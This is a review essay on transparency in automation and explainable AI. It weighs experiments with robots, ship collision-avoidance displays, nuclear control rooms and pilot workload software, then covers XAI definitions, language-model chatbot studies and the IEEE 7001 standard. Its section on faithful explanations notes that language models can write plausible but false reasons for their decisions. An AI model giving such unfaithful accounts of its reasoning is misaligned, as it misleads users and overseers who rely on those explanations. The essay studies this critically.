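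In the third study, 73 people talked with Pepper, a humanoid robot, which guessed their age and identified a flower they showed it. For 34 of them, the robot explained how it had done so. These participants rated its transparency at 4.69 on average, compared with 3.96 for those who heard no explanation, a medium-sized difference. Need did not differ significantly between the groups. Scores on the perception scale correlated fairly well (about 0.6) with ratings of explainability and predictability from an existing questionnaire about robots.

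This experiment also shows how far perceived transparency can be from actual understanding. A hidden experimenter controlled Pepper and produced its age estimates by adding one year to the age each participant had written on a form. The experimenter also watched through a camera and supplied the name of the flower. The robot's explanations were therefore fictional, but the people who heard them felt better informed, and one wrote that Pepper "precisely explained how he managed to do so".

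With the explanation, average ratings were higher on all ten statements, including those on how to use the robot and what it would do next, although Pepper had explained only how it guessed ages and recognised plants. Participants' general attitude to robots accounted for about twice as much of the variation in ratings as the explanation did. A company comparing two products with this scale would need to make sure that one group of users wasn't fonder of technology than the other.

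The need scale has had less testing, because no study has yet tried to change how much transparency people need. Four of the professionals had doubts about it. Their concerns included that users may not know what they need, that the question itself may make them want more, and that most ratings may be near the top of the scale. In the robot study, the average need rating was 5.87 out of 7. If people report a high need for transparency for every product, subtracting the perception rating from the need rating adds little information beyond the perception rating itself. The differences between the washing machine, YouTube and the chatbot suggest the problem is not that severe.

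Hein and colleagues list further limits. Most of their participants were young, with an average age of about 27 in the first and third studies. The researchers did not examine cultural differences and have not yet tried the scales on high-risk technology. They plan to use the scales next in hospitals.

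## Does showing more about the automation make people understand it better?

Extra information sometimes improves people's understanding of automation, but few experiments have tested this directly. In a direct test, researchers change what a display shows and then check what people know about the automation. Many researchers change the display but measure something else, such as how quickly people respond, how often they accept advice or how hard they feel they are working.

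The literature on this question is small. For their review, Van de Merwe and colleagues searched three databases for work published between 2000 and the start of 2021 and found 1,714 records. Only 17 were experiments that compared more and less informative displays in safety-critical work and reported situation awareness, mental workload or performance. Nine of the 17 measured situation awareness, which is the closest of the three to understanding. Twelve used participants who were not experts in the work they were simulating, and the smallest study had ten people.

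### Experiments that tested understanding

In one experiment in the review, software proposed mission plans to a helicopter crew working with drones, and the researchers added symbols showing its reasons, predictions and uncertainty. They measured situation awareness with SAGAT, which freezes the simulation to test what people know, and with SART, in which people rate their own awareness. Participants scored higher on SAGAT with the added symbols, but their own ratings did not change. Using only the ratings, the researchers would have concluded that the symbols did not improve awareness.

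This was the only experiment in the review that measured situation awareness while people responded to the automation's proposals, as the navigator does when her collision-avoidance system advises a turn. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe a promising effect on situation awareness for this kind of work in their abstract, but they say more accurately in their discussion that there is too little data to draw a conclusion.

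An experiment with 34 navigators compared four displays that disclosed different amounts about a collision-avoidance system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues report in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload* that more disclosure improved the navigators' situation awareness without increasing their workload. Complex traffic generally reduced situation awareness, but the fuller displays cancelled out its effect on comprehension, so the navigators could still follow the system's reasoning.

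This is the strongest evidence here that disclosure can produce understanding, because the participants were professionals and the researchers tested how well they understood the system itself. Some improvement was to be expected, since navigators whose screens give no reasons have to infer them. But navigators with the fuller screen could still have overlooked or misread the reasons, and the results suggest that they generally did not.

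Despite this improvement, the navigators took longer to comprehend the system's decisions and planned actions when the display showed its reasoning. A navigator with several minutes to spare may accept the delay, but one who must turn at once may not be able to. Van de Merwe and colleagues therefore advise caution in time-critical work. A measure that combines accuracy and speed, such as the functional transparency score for car displays, might rank the fuller display above or below the simpler one, depending on how heavily it weights the delay.

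Added information can also be too obvious to help. In another experiment in the review, people supervised a robot that reported what it saw and did, with messages such as "I see an obstacle on the right, so I am turning left". A fuller version added that the purpose was to avoid a collision. This made no difference to people's situation awareness or performance, but they reported a higher workload, mainly on the scale for physical demand, perhaps because they had more to read. They probably learned very little from the longer message, because most people can guess why a robot turns away from an obstacle.

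### Inside the nuclear control room

Skraaning and Jamieson ran three nuclear simulator experiments with licensed crews, which are among the most realistic in the field. In the two on component automation, they displayed the automation's activity next to the components and added dedicated displays for monitoring controllers and programs in detail, along with messages about what the automation was doing.

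According to van de Merwe and colleagues, crews with this information responded faster to disturbances, detected more deviations in the plant and achieved more of their goals, such as completing every step of a start-up sequence. They also found the task less complex. These results concern performance and workload. The researchers measured situation awareness with SART, which records how aware operators feel. The ratings did not change in the first experiment, where the messages reported only what equipment had failed, but rose in the second, where spoken messages also explained why.

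The higher ratings are consistent with better understanding, but an operator may feel well informed because he has a clear picture of the plant, even if he knows little about the automation. He may also perform better because he spends less time searching. If a valve's automatic closure appears right beside the valve, he finds it sooner, whether or not he understands why the valve closed.

In the third experiment, software carried out the procedures for starting the plant from cold while the crew supervised. In one condition, the crew had to work out the state of the plant from its process measurements. In the other, they had two more displays showing the current step, planned actions, alerts and a history of what the software had done. Situation awareness, workload and achievement of goals were no different, but crews detected fewer deviations and checked system information less often when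 they had the extra displays.

Skraaning and Jamieson therefore warn against assuming that the benefits extend from component automation to agents. The warning is sound, but the experiment doesn't show that the agent was the cause, because the researchers changed where the information appeared as well as the kind of automation. In the component experiments, much of the information appeared beside the equipment operators were already watching, whereas the agent had separate displays. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that these displays drew attention away from the plant, and that the crews may not have had the capacity to monitor both. An experiment that put an agent's reasons on the main plant display could help separate the two explanations.

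### Army pilots and a hidden display

A recent experiment seems at first to show that extra information made understanding worse. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested 24 US Army aviators on a desktop simulation. The pilots simultaneously watched warning lights, answered radio calls, kept a moving circle on a target and managed fuel. The software estimated their workload from the tasks in progress. It could take over a task when the workload became too high and give one back when it became too low.

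In the transparent condition, the pilots had a panel showing the software's estimate of their workload and the thresholds at which it would act. The panel also let them adjust, to some extent, how the software made its decisions. In the opaque condition, they had only the row of switches that appeared in both conditions. The researchers also varied how tasks were transferred between pilot and software. In the voluntary condition, the software suggested a change by altering the colour of a switch, and the pilot decided whether to make it. In the forced condition, the software made the change itself.

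The researchers tested understanding with SAGAT. One comprehension question was which tasks had been automated during the previous round. The table gives some of the average scores.

| Measure | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension questions (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection questions (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
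| Self-rated understanding (1 to 7) | 4.46 | 4.22 | 4.33 | 4.43 |
| Multitasking efficiency (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Self-rated workload (0 to 100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |

Vogl and colleagues conclude that the opaque displays improved comprehension and projection and reduced workload, and they recommend them as the default for demanding operations. Their own figures support only the claim about comprehension. Projection scores and multitasking efficiency were much higher with the panel. The pilots also did slightly better with the panel at watching the warning lights, although the researchers say it hurt them on that task too. The pilots' ratings of workload and of their own understanding did not differ significantly between the displays.

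The mistake may have come from the scoring. The researchers reversed the sign of some performance measures so that higher numbers would mean a higher workload, which makes it easy to read an improvement as a decline. They also relied on statistical tests that combined many measures. These tests can show that two displays produced different patterns of scores, but not which display was better. Unless the averages are wrong, the recommendation to hide the panel does not follow from them.

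The higher projection scores are weak evidence that the panel improved understanding of the automation. The researchers' example of a projection question is how many seconds remained until the next request for a workload rating, which has little to do with what the automation would do. The comprehension question about automated tasks is more relevant, and the panel somewhat lowered comprehension scores, mostly in the forced condition.

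Who decided when the software took over a task made a larger difference. With the panel, comprehension rose from 0.57 when the software took over by itself to 0.82 when the pilot decided. A pilot who has just agreed to hand over the radio is likely to remember that it is automated. If transparency is comprehension, letting pilots decide made the automation more transparent to them, even though it involved little more than a coloured switch.

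### The record of the SAT model

If the SAT model is right, adding its levels of information should improve people's awareness of an agent. Bhaskara reviewed five of the early studies behind the model, and only the one with the supply robot measured situation awareness. In that study, predictions helped, but the auras showing uncertainty added no further benefit.

Most early results concern performance, and they are inconsistent. People generally performed better when the agent gave its reasons, but in two studies further information made them perform worse. The additional information did not seem to affect response time or self-rated workload.

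The effects on trust and usability ratings differ between studies. Mercado and colleagues had participants choose plans for unmanned vehicles and found that trust rose only when the display included uncertainty. In the supply-robot study, by Selkowitz and colleagues, trust rose when the display gave the robot's reasons, and adding information about uncertainty did not increase it further. Usability ratings in Mercado's experiment were higher with reasons and uncertainty, whereas Stowers and colleagues found that uncertainty lowered them. Perhaps people welcome a warning of uncertainty in one task and find it a nuisance in another, but the displays also differed in what they showed at each level, so we can't tell from these studies whether the task explains the different results.

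Skraaning and colleagues included later studies and found the evidence unconvincing. In one newer study, people supervised a robot following a path, and extra information had no effect on their situation awareness. Skraaning and colleagues note that experiments would test the model better if they included a baseline condition. Comparing level 1 with level 2 may show whether reasons help, but not whether level 1 is better than telling people nothing about the agent.

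In their summary of the supply-robot study, they report that several results matched the model's predictions but that the effects were small, with an η² of 0.6 to 0.7. Eta squared (η²) is the share of the variation in scores associated with the difference between conditions. By the usual convention for a closely related version of the statistic, 0.01 is small, 0.06 is medium and 0.14 is large. The reported values are puzzling because 0.6 would be a very large effect. It would mean that the choice of display accounted for 60% of the variation in people's awareness.

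The most likely explanation for the reported values of 0.6 to 0.7 is a missing zero. Values of 0.06 to 0.07 would be medium effects, which still support the model more than Skraaning and colleagues' description suggests. If 0.6 to 0.7 is correct, the study strongly supports some of the model's predictions. The later summary isn't a reliable source for this effect size until it is checked against the original 2016 paper by Selkowitz and colleagues.

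### Why following advice is not understanding

Many experiments mainly measure whether people accept the automation's advice, which they can do without understanding it. If the automation is right 75% of the time, someone who accepts its advice on every trial without reading it will also be right 75% of the time. A new display that persuades people to accept advice more often may therefore raise their scores without improving their understanding.

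Looking at good and bad advice separately is more informative. Someone who understands why the adviser recommends a plan should be better at both accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. Early results were encouraging. In van de Merwe and colleagues' review, three studies in which people responded to proposals found that extra information improved both, and one found no effect.

Later experiments with unmanned vehicles were less encouraging. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, the 131 students each judged 200 missions, half with each version of the screen. The adviser was wrong on a quarter of the missions. It either overlooked something that affected a vehicle, such as rain, or miscalculated its effect. The fuller screen exposed these mistakes. For instance, if the adviser had overlooked the rain, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not on the adviser's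 graph.

With the fuller screen, the students accepted good advice more often, decided faster, reported less workload and trusted the adviser more. But they were no better at rejecting bad advice, even though they had the evidence of each error in front of them.

The researchers nevertheless report that students became better at telling good advice from bad. To see how both results can be true, suppose an operator accepts 80% of good advice and 40% of bad advice. Researchers summarise her ability to tell them apart with a measure called d′ (pronounced "d prime"):

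d′ = z(share of good advice accepted) − z(share of bad advice accepted)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell-shaped normal curve. The operator's d′ is about 1.1. The table shows what happens if a new display changes her behaviour in different ways.

| Operator's behaviour | Good advice accepted | Bad advice accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 80% | 40% | 1.1 |
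| Accepts more good advice only | 90% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Simply agrees more | 90% | 57% | 1.1 |
| Discriminates better, with no greater tendency to agree | 85% | 32% | 1.5 |

The students' results resemble the second row. Their d′ rose, which means they got better at telling good advice from bad. But they also became more inclined to agree, which probably kept them from rejecting bad advice more often. On a ship, a navigator with results like those in the second row would follow more good advice but make just as many dangerous turns.

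Extra information can even persuade people without helping them judge the advice. The researchers cite a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, also on unmanned vehicles, in which extra information made people more inclined to agree with the automation, less likely to reject bad advice and worse at telling good advice from bad. A screen full of reasons and calculations may make the automation seem more competent than it is.

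### Asking people to spot the error

*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) came closer to testing understanding. Its 193 participants also chose between plans for unmanned vehicles. They had to accept or reject the adviser's plan and decide whether the information behind it was accurate. Sometimes the adviser miscalculated but still recommended the better plan, and participants who accepted that plan without noticing the mistake got no credit.

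The medium display gave the adviser's final scores for each vehicle. The high display also showed how the adviser had reached them, including which hazards it had considered and how much each one changed the score. When the recommended plan was right, participants gave the full correct answer 88% of the time with the medium display and 94% with the high display. They also made correct decisions faster with the high display, taking 13.5 seconds on average instead of 18.

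Guessing explains some of these high scores. For half of the participants, the adviser was reliable on 90% of missions, so someone who always answered "accurate information, good plan" would have been fully correct at least 90% of the time when the plan was right. But the high display helped the other half most, and their adviser was reliable on only 65% of missions. They had more reason to check its work, and the display seems to have helped them do so. This is reasonable evidence that they understood more about the advice they accepted.

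The high display made no overall difference on missions where the plan was wrong. With the more reliable adviser, participants rejected 65% of the bad plans using the high display and 67% using the medium one. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people who had learned to expect good advice did not look closely at the details. They can't tell from their data whether participants ignored the information or read it without understanding it, and they recommend eye tracking to find out. The high display also did not increase trust or people's confidence in their correct decisions.

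### Telling people how the adviser works

A designer can also disclose information before the task begins. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer and colleagues reused the simulated ship and imperfect steering aid from their earlier research. They told 72 students in advance that the aid took the collision rules into account, along with safety and efficiency. This was meant to make students more willing to turn left, against the usual rule, when the aid advised it, because they would know that its advice already accounted for the rule.

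Pharmer and colleagues conclude that the explanation worked, because the students followed correct advice to turn left 61% of the time, compared with 48% in the earlier experiment. However, their introduction gives the earlier figure for advice to turn left as 63%, which would mean there was no increase. The 48% figure may cover only the trials on which the aid was correct. The researchers had also changed the aid, which did not take the collision rules into account in the earlier experiment, so the students may have responded to different advice as well as to the explanation.

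The students' compliance is weak evidence of how well they understood the aid. They followed correct advice to turn 72% of the time and incorrect advice 68% of the time, a difference too small to suggest that they could reliably tell correct advice from incorrect. Nobody asked them what the aid had considered or why it recommended a particular turn.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave about half of 56 students a number between 65% and 80% showing how confident the aid was in its advice. The aid was more often wrong when this number was low. The number did not significantly affect how often students followed advice to turn (75% of the time with it, 72% without), how safe their turns were or how much they trusted the aid.

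The vehicle experiment with 131 students helps explain why confidence information can fail. About half of the students also learned whether the adviser was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. When the adviser was only somewhat confident, they rejected more bad advice, but they also rejected more good advice. The labels changed how willing they were to agree, but didn't improve their judgement of whether a particular plan was right. Being wary is useful if the warning is rare and accurate, but the students still had to work out what was wrong with the plan.

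Trust is no better as a substitute for understanding. In Pharmer and colleagues' first experiment, students' trust in the aid correlated at 0.45 with how often they followed it, so trust accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in compliance. A student might follow an aid she distrusts because she has no better idea, or ignore one she trusts because she prefers to turn right.

### Two meta-analyses with different answers

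Two meta-analyses, which statistically combine the results of many experiments, have also reached conclusions that seem incompatible.

Sargent, Walters and Wickens published their analysis in 2023. Pharmer and colleagues, who include Wickens, report that it found a large benefit of transparency for the accuracy of people and automation working together, and a medium benefit for speed. They report that it also found increases in situation awareness and in how much people depended on the automation. But later in the same paper they describe the effect on accuracy as small to medium, and the effect on compliance as medium to large. The size of the benefit is therefore best checked in the original analysis.

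Rajabiyazdi, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, combined ten studies of task performance and could not conclude that transparency improves it on average. This does not show that transparency has no effect. If extra information helps a lot in some experiments and not at all in others, ten studies may be too few to estimate the average effect precisely, even if the best estimate is positive. The conclusion also covers comparable studies that nobody has run yet, so it needs stronger evidence than a conclusion about these ten alone.

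The analyses probably also counted different things as transparency. Sargent and colleagues included displays of the raw data behind the automation's advice, ratings of its confidence, and instructions about how its algorithm works. Rajabiyazdi describes the project as a study of "automation transparency interventions" without stating the rules for choosing experiments. But Rajabiyazdi began the work in a research group led by Skraaning and Jamieson, who define transparency as what the interface makes observable. That definition would exclude instructions given before the task.

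Two of the experiments above show how much such a decision matters. Confidence information brought no overall benefit in either the ship experiment or the vehicle experiment with 131 students. Pharmer and colleagues treat confidence as a form of transparency, so their result counts against transparency. In the vehicle experiment, the researchers treated it separately and reported that transparency improved every outcome except the rejection of bad advice. A meta-analysis that counted confidence information as transparency would include both results, and so would find less benefit from transparency than one that excluded them.

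A review's rules about which publications to include also matter. Van de Merwe and colleagues excluded technical reports, and a review that did the same today would have to leave out the Army experiment with 24 pilots. They also included only studies of safety-critical work, and they did not attempt a meta-analysis because some studies reported too few statistics. If the studies that report too few statistics are mostly ones with weak results, a meta-analysis that leaves them out will make transparency look more effective than it is.

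The choice of outcome may explain some of the remaining difference. "Accuracy" can mean the share of correct decisions, while "task performance" can also include detecting threats or completing a procedure. The nuclear experiment with procedure automation would lower an average based on detecting faults, but would not be included in one based on accepting and rejecting advice. Neither average measures understanding. Sargent and colleagues' result for situation awareness comes closer, although it would be more convincing if it separated knowledge tests from self-ratings.

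### What each definition allows researchers to conclude

Nearly all of these experiments are about transparency if transparency means disclosure, because the researchers varied what people were told. The experiments give good evidence that disclosure can help people accept sound advice, usually without making the work feel harder. Only two studies in van de Merwe and colleagues' review found a higher workload. The evidence is much weaker that disclosure helps people catch the automation's mistakes, which is the benefit that matters most when the automation fails. The effect of disclosure also depends on where the information appears and how much time people have to read it.

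If transparency means the user's understanding, most of the same experiments did not measure it. Higher acceptance rates, faster responses and higher trust ratings do not show that people understood the automation better. The navigator, helicopter and supply robot studies provide better evidence because the researchers tested what people knew. Participants in Gegoff and colleagues' study also had to show that they knew whether the adviser's information was sound.

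Under this definition, researchers who claim that transparency improves performance would also have to show that people performed better because they understood more. In an experiment that changes only the display, the extra information might help in other ways, such as by saving the operator a search. A researcher could measure both understanding and performance to see whether the people who learned most from the new display also improved most, though some of them might simply be more capable.

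If transparency is a disposition, the experiment with 34 navigators supports the claim that the fuller collision-avoidance displays make the system's reasoning transparent to trained navigators who have time to read them. The navigators took longer to understand the fuller displays, which is a reason to test the displays again with a deadline before calling them transparent in an emergency.

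## How does research on explainable AI handle the same split?

A collision-avoidance system can show the navigator the reason for a turn only if somebody knows the reason. Engineers who wrote its rules by hand know why it advises a turn. But if the system learned from recorded encounters and calculates its advice with a neural network, a program with many layers and often millions of adjustable numbers, even its engineers may be unable to explain the advice. Researchers in explainable AI work on this problem, and they too disagree about whether transparency is a feature of the design or the user's understanding. For them, "the design" can mean either the model, which is the part of the software that turns inputs into outputs, or the explanation that comes with it.

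### Readable models and post hoc explanations

Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of about 400 publications, call a model transparent if it is understandable by itself. They describe three levels, each stricter than the last:

- A model is algorithmically transparent if a user can understand the process that leads from any input to its output.
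- It is decomposable if a person can also understand every input, number and calculation in it without extra tools.
- It is simulatable if a person can think through the whole model at once.

A rule such as "turn to starboard if the other ship will pass within a mile" is simulatable because an officer can run through it in her head. She can't do that with a system of 5,000 such rules, but the system may still be decomposable because she can read any one of them.

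An opaque model needs a post hoc explanation, usually from a separate technique applied to the finished model. For the ship's neural network, a second program might score how strongly each nearby vessel influenced the advice, find a similar encounter in the training data, or build a simpler model that imitates the network. "Post hoc" here means after the model is built, so the explanation can still appear on the navigator's screen with the advice.

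Engineers accept opaque models because these models often perform better. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues describe a trade-off between performance and transparency, but it doesn't always hold. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) cites several studies in which simple models were as accurate as complex ones.

### The model, the explanation and the user

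*A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan, 2018) defines transparent AI as a system that provides information about how it makes decisions. It separates the transparency of the system from the readability of the model inside it, so a neural network with a post hoc explanation can be transparent by this definition but not by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues'. Skraaning and colleagues noticed this inconsistency and thought Mohseni and colleagues' usage was close to seeing-into transparency in human factors.

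Mohseni and colleagues also use another term for what Endsley called transparency. They call a system "intelligible" if its users can understand and predict it, and treat transparency as one way to achieve that. This separates the cause from the effect, but they don't always maintain the distinction. For example, they describe a study of a social media news feed in which researchers evaluated "algorithmic transparency" by measuring such things as users' awareness of how the feed worked.

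Shin and Park (2019), in *Role of fairness, accountability, and transparency in algorithmic affordance*, studied how users perceive these three qualities and how those perceptions relate to trust. Hein and colleagues quote them as denying that transparency can be measured as a feature of algorithms. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They think a person's understanding is hard to measure objectively, but that it is possible to measure how far a model's internals can be explained, for instance by counting the parameters a simplification removes.

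Both sides are partly right. Anyone can count a model's parameters without consulting a user, but only users can show whether a model with fewer parameters is easier to understand. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues concede much of this when they call understandability "a two-sided matter" that depends on the audience. They give the example of linear regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. It meets all three of their levels of transparency, yet they say that people without expertise may need a post hoc explanation of it. A model that is understandable "by itself" must therefore be understandable to somebody in particular, as it would be if transparency were a disposition.

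The table shows whether each of three systems counts as transparent if transparency requires a readable model (Barredo Arrieta and colleagues), disclosed information (Mohseni and colleagues) or a favourable perception among users (Shin and Park).

| System | Readable model? | Information disclosed? | Perceived as transparent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule that users never see, with advice that baffles them | Yes | No | No |
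| Neural network with an explanation that users find clear | No | Yes | Yes |
| Simple rule on the screen that baffles users | Yes | Yes | No |

None of the three requires users to understand the system correctly. Users of the neural network may find its explanation clear and still misunderstand the network.

The National Academies separate display transparency from explainability, which covers the system's reasons and usually comes afterwards. Their glossary says AI explainability requires explanations to be satisfactory, accurate and efficient. Accuracy can be checked against the model, but whether an explanation is satisfactory depends on who receives it. The glossary also blurs the distinction between transparency and explainability by equating transparent approaches with "white-box AI", meaning approaches that can explain how they behave.

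The navigator's red symbol has a different label in each of these vocabularies. In the SAT model it is level 2 transparency, because it marks the ship that caused the turn. The National Academies would class it as explainability because it gives a reason, even though it appears in real time. If the advice came from a neural network, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues would call the symbol a post hoc explanation of a model that is not transparent.

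### Predicting a model and catching its errors

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues proposed a way to study interpretability without settling the dispute. They argued that nobody can directly vary or measure how interpretable a model is, but researchers can vary parts of its design, such as the number of inputs, and measure what people can then do, such as predict its output. In four experiments with 3,800 people, they found that showing a model's workings sometimes made people worse at catching its mistakes.

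Participants estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with help from a linear regression model. The model used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area for some participants, and eight inputs, including the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway, for others. Some people in each group saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom, while the rest saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments, and the two models predicted the same price for nearly all of them.

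The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group that had no model. The others first guessed what their model would predict. People who saw the weights of the two-input model guessed best, while people who saw the weights of the eight-input model guessed worse than everyone else, including those who saw no weights. The researchers had not planned the comparison between the eight-input model and hidden weights, but the result held when they repeated the experiment with 750 new people and much lower prices. So people can see the workings of a readable model and still predict it less well than people who can't see them.

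After seeing the model's prediction, participants estimated the price themselves. On ordinary apartments, they would have been more accurate on average if they had copied the model. But people who saw the weights of the two-input model followed it no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-input model.

The study also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms without adjusting for the odd combination. People who saw the model's weights corrected this mistake less than people who didn't, even though the weight that caused it was among those they saw.

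The researchers suspected that the numbers had distracted people from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they learned about the model, and those who saw the weights no longer did worse. In the fourth, some of the 800 participants got a red warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Seeing the weights made people worse at correcting the model if they got no warning, but made no significant difference if they did.

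These results are consistent with information overload but don't prove it. A warning that names the problem would help people regardless of why they had missed it, and nobody measured the participants' attention or workload. Another possible explanation for the first two experiments is that people stuck too closely to their guess about the model's prediction, which was still on the screen. This can't be the whole explanation, because the effect remained in the fourth experiment, which left out the guess.

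The participants were also members of the public who received a flat fee, so a poor estimate did not reduce their pay. Professionals might read the weights more carefully. A readable model did help the researchers, who used its weights to work out where it would fail and designed the odd apartments accordingly.

Later results are mixed too. *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (Naik, Passi and colleagues, 2026) summarises research in which explanations helped inconsistently, particularly when users knew little about the subject, and flawed explanations made people rely on AI too much. In the vehicle experiment, seeing more of an adviser's reasoning helped the 131 students accept good advice but not reject bad advice.

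### Systems built on language models

In *Transparent by Design, Usable in Practice?*, Schott, Hienert and Kern (2026) tested a chatbot that helps people choose a laptop. A large language model handles the conversation, but a separate program with fixed rules ranks the laptops, penalizing each one for requirements it fails to meet. A button labelled "Why this ranking?" opens a chart and a written summary, and a further click shows the exact penalties. The explanation is accurate because it uses the same numbers as the ranking program.

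Four of the seven participants still found it hard to interpret, and the researchers rated this the most severe problem in the study. One participant wanted to know why the price penalty was 34%. Another was looking for a good match and said the scale seemed backwards, because a higher number meant a worse one. A third difficulty was that the chatbot inferred some requirements, so a laptop could be penalized for having too little storage when the customer had never mentioned storage.

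Other participants liked the feature, and one described the chatbot's answers as "transparent and fair". The study had seven participants and no second version for comparison, so it can't show how common the confusion would be or whether a simpler explanation would work better. The researchers also didn't test what participants had understood. But the complaints are specific enough to act on, and Schott and colleagues propose showing how well each laptop matches instead of how heavily the program penalised it. This would disclose much the same facts in a form customers might find easier to use.

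Layout mattered in a larger experiment reported in *Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026), in which 372 people wrote short essays on policy questions with help from a chatbot that cited its sources. Every version gave the same details about each source, but showed them in a folding list, in a box that opened under the cursor, at the end of the answer, or in a sidebar next to the relevant text. As the number of citations rose, people with the sidebar scored higher for critical thinking and for combining evidence than people with the other layouts.

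All four versions would have ranked equally on a count of disclosed facts. However, the scores came from an automated assessment of critical thinking, not from a test of what people knew about the chatbot. A source shows the reader where to check a claim, but not how the language model arrived at its answer. Participants also had to cite at least four sources, so they had more reason than most people to open them.

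Developers and users of multi-agent AI systems want different information. Naik and colleagues interviewed 13 employees of a large technology company who had built such systems, in which several language models divide up a task and exchange messages. The interviewees wanted developers to have logs of those messages and a view of what each agent knew when it made a decision, because an error by one agent can spread to the others. They thought users should get summaries and a plain account of what the system can't do. One said that companies rarely publish such an account.

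Naik and colleagues therefore separate developer-focused from user-focused transparency, and add a third kind for auditors and regulators. They warn that these can conflict, since a full log may overwhelm a user and a short summary may omit what an auditor needs. The interviewees all worked for one company and had built such systems themselves, so their views on what ordinary users need are informed guesses. Explainable AI has relied on such guesses before. Skraaning and colleagues note that its methods were originally meant for developers, and operators and other users became a concern later.

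### Tests under pressure

Human factors researchers have experience testing people who are busy, which could help this field. The apartment participants considered one apartment at a time and had nothing else to watch, whereas a navigator may have to judge the system's advice while answering the radio and tracking three other ships. The 34 navigators who tried the collision-avoidance displays needed more time when the screen showed the system's reasoning, which an untimed test would not have shown.

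The same methods could help settle why visible weights hurt people in the apartment experiments. Researchers could repeat the experiments with a deadline or a second task, such as monitoring warning lights. If overload is the cause, showing the weights should do more harm as people get busier. Researchers could also test the remedies under these conditions. Asking people for their own estimate first seemed to help in the third experiment, but a navigator with two minutes to act may not have time to plan her own turn before looking at the system's.

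### Is the explanation true?

Human-factors researchers can learn from explainable AI researchers, who ask whether an explanation is faithful, meaning true to the model. The question hardly arises in many human-factors experiments, because the experimenters program the automation themselves and know that the reason on the screen is the one it used. But the designer of a display for a neural network has to rely on a post hoc technique, and Mohseni and colleagues warn that its fidelity is uncertain.

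Language models make the problem worse because they can write a plausible reason for almost any decision. Mei, Saxon and colleagues (2023), in *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency*, want explanations to be honest as well as understandable and relevant to what users see the system do. They are wary of showing the public a score for each input's influence on a decision, since a company could use such scores to win trust that its system doesn't deserve.

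Mei and colleagues also report two signs of an unfaithful explanation, from a survey by Jacovi and Goldberg. One is that the explanation doesn't match the decision. On the ship, this would happen if the system advised a turn to starboard but gave a reason to turn to port. The other is that the system explains similar cases with similar outcomes differently. It would do this if it gave a fishing boat as the reason in one encounter and shallow water in another that was almost identical.

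An explanation can pass both checks and still be false. Suppose the system always cites the collision rules when it advises a turn to starboard, but its advice is actually based on shallow water. A more direct check would be to replay the encounter without the stated cause. If the display gives the fishing boat as the reason, and the system advises the same turn with the boat removed, the explanation is suspect, although another factor may have been enough to produce the same advice.

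Such checks matter whether researchers define transparency as a feature of the design or as the user's understanding. False reasons on a screen disclose nothing about the system, however many there are. Ratings won't reveal the problem, since the people who heard the robot Pepper's fictional explanations rated it as more transparent. A test of understanding can also miss it if the researcher takes the correct answers from the explanation without checking the explanation against the model. A navigator who has learned a false reason for the turn will then get full marks.

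## Which meaning do standards and law use?

Most technical standards define transparency as disclosure, while the European Union's AI Act mixes disclosure with understanding. The definition matters because someone must decide whether a product passes. An assessor can check disclosure by going through the product's screens, manual and logs, but testing understanding also requires deciding how many wrong answers are too many.

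### IEEE 7001

IEEE, an engineers' association that also writes technical standards, published IEEE 7001 in March 2022. The standard applies to all autonomous systems, from care robots to medical diagnosis software. Winfield and colleagues (2021) describe the draft in *IEEE P7001*. They cite a survey in which 73 of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines included transparency, more than any other principle, and complain that such documents define it vaguely and in different ways.

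The draft defines transparency as a transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of an action or decision, and presented "at a level of abstraction and in a form meaningful to the stakeholder". This transfer is disclosure, and an assessor can check its honesty by comparing the information with the software. But "meaningful to the stakeholder" makes transparency depend partly on what a person can understand, much as "afford an operator's comprehension" does in the SAT model's definition. A log of raw radar signals could be honest and relevant but meaningless to the navigator.

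The standard has a separate scale, from 0 (no transparency) to 5, for each of five groups of stakeholders: users, the general public (including bystanders), safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. The table summarises the draft's requirements on two of the scales, as they apply to robots.

| Level | For users | For accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
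| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor readings, commands and the robot's actions |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | A log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | A "what would you do if…?" function | A log that also includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

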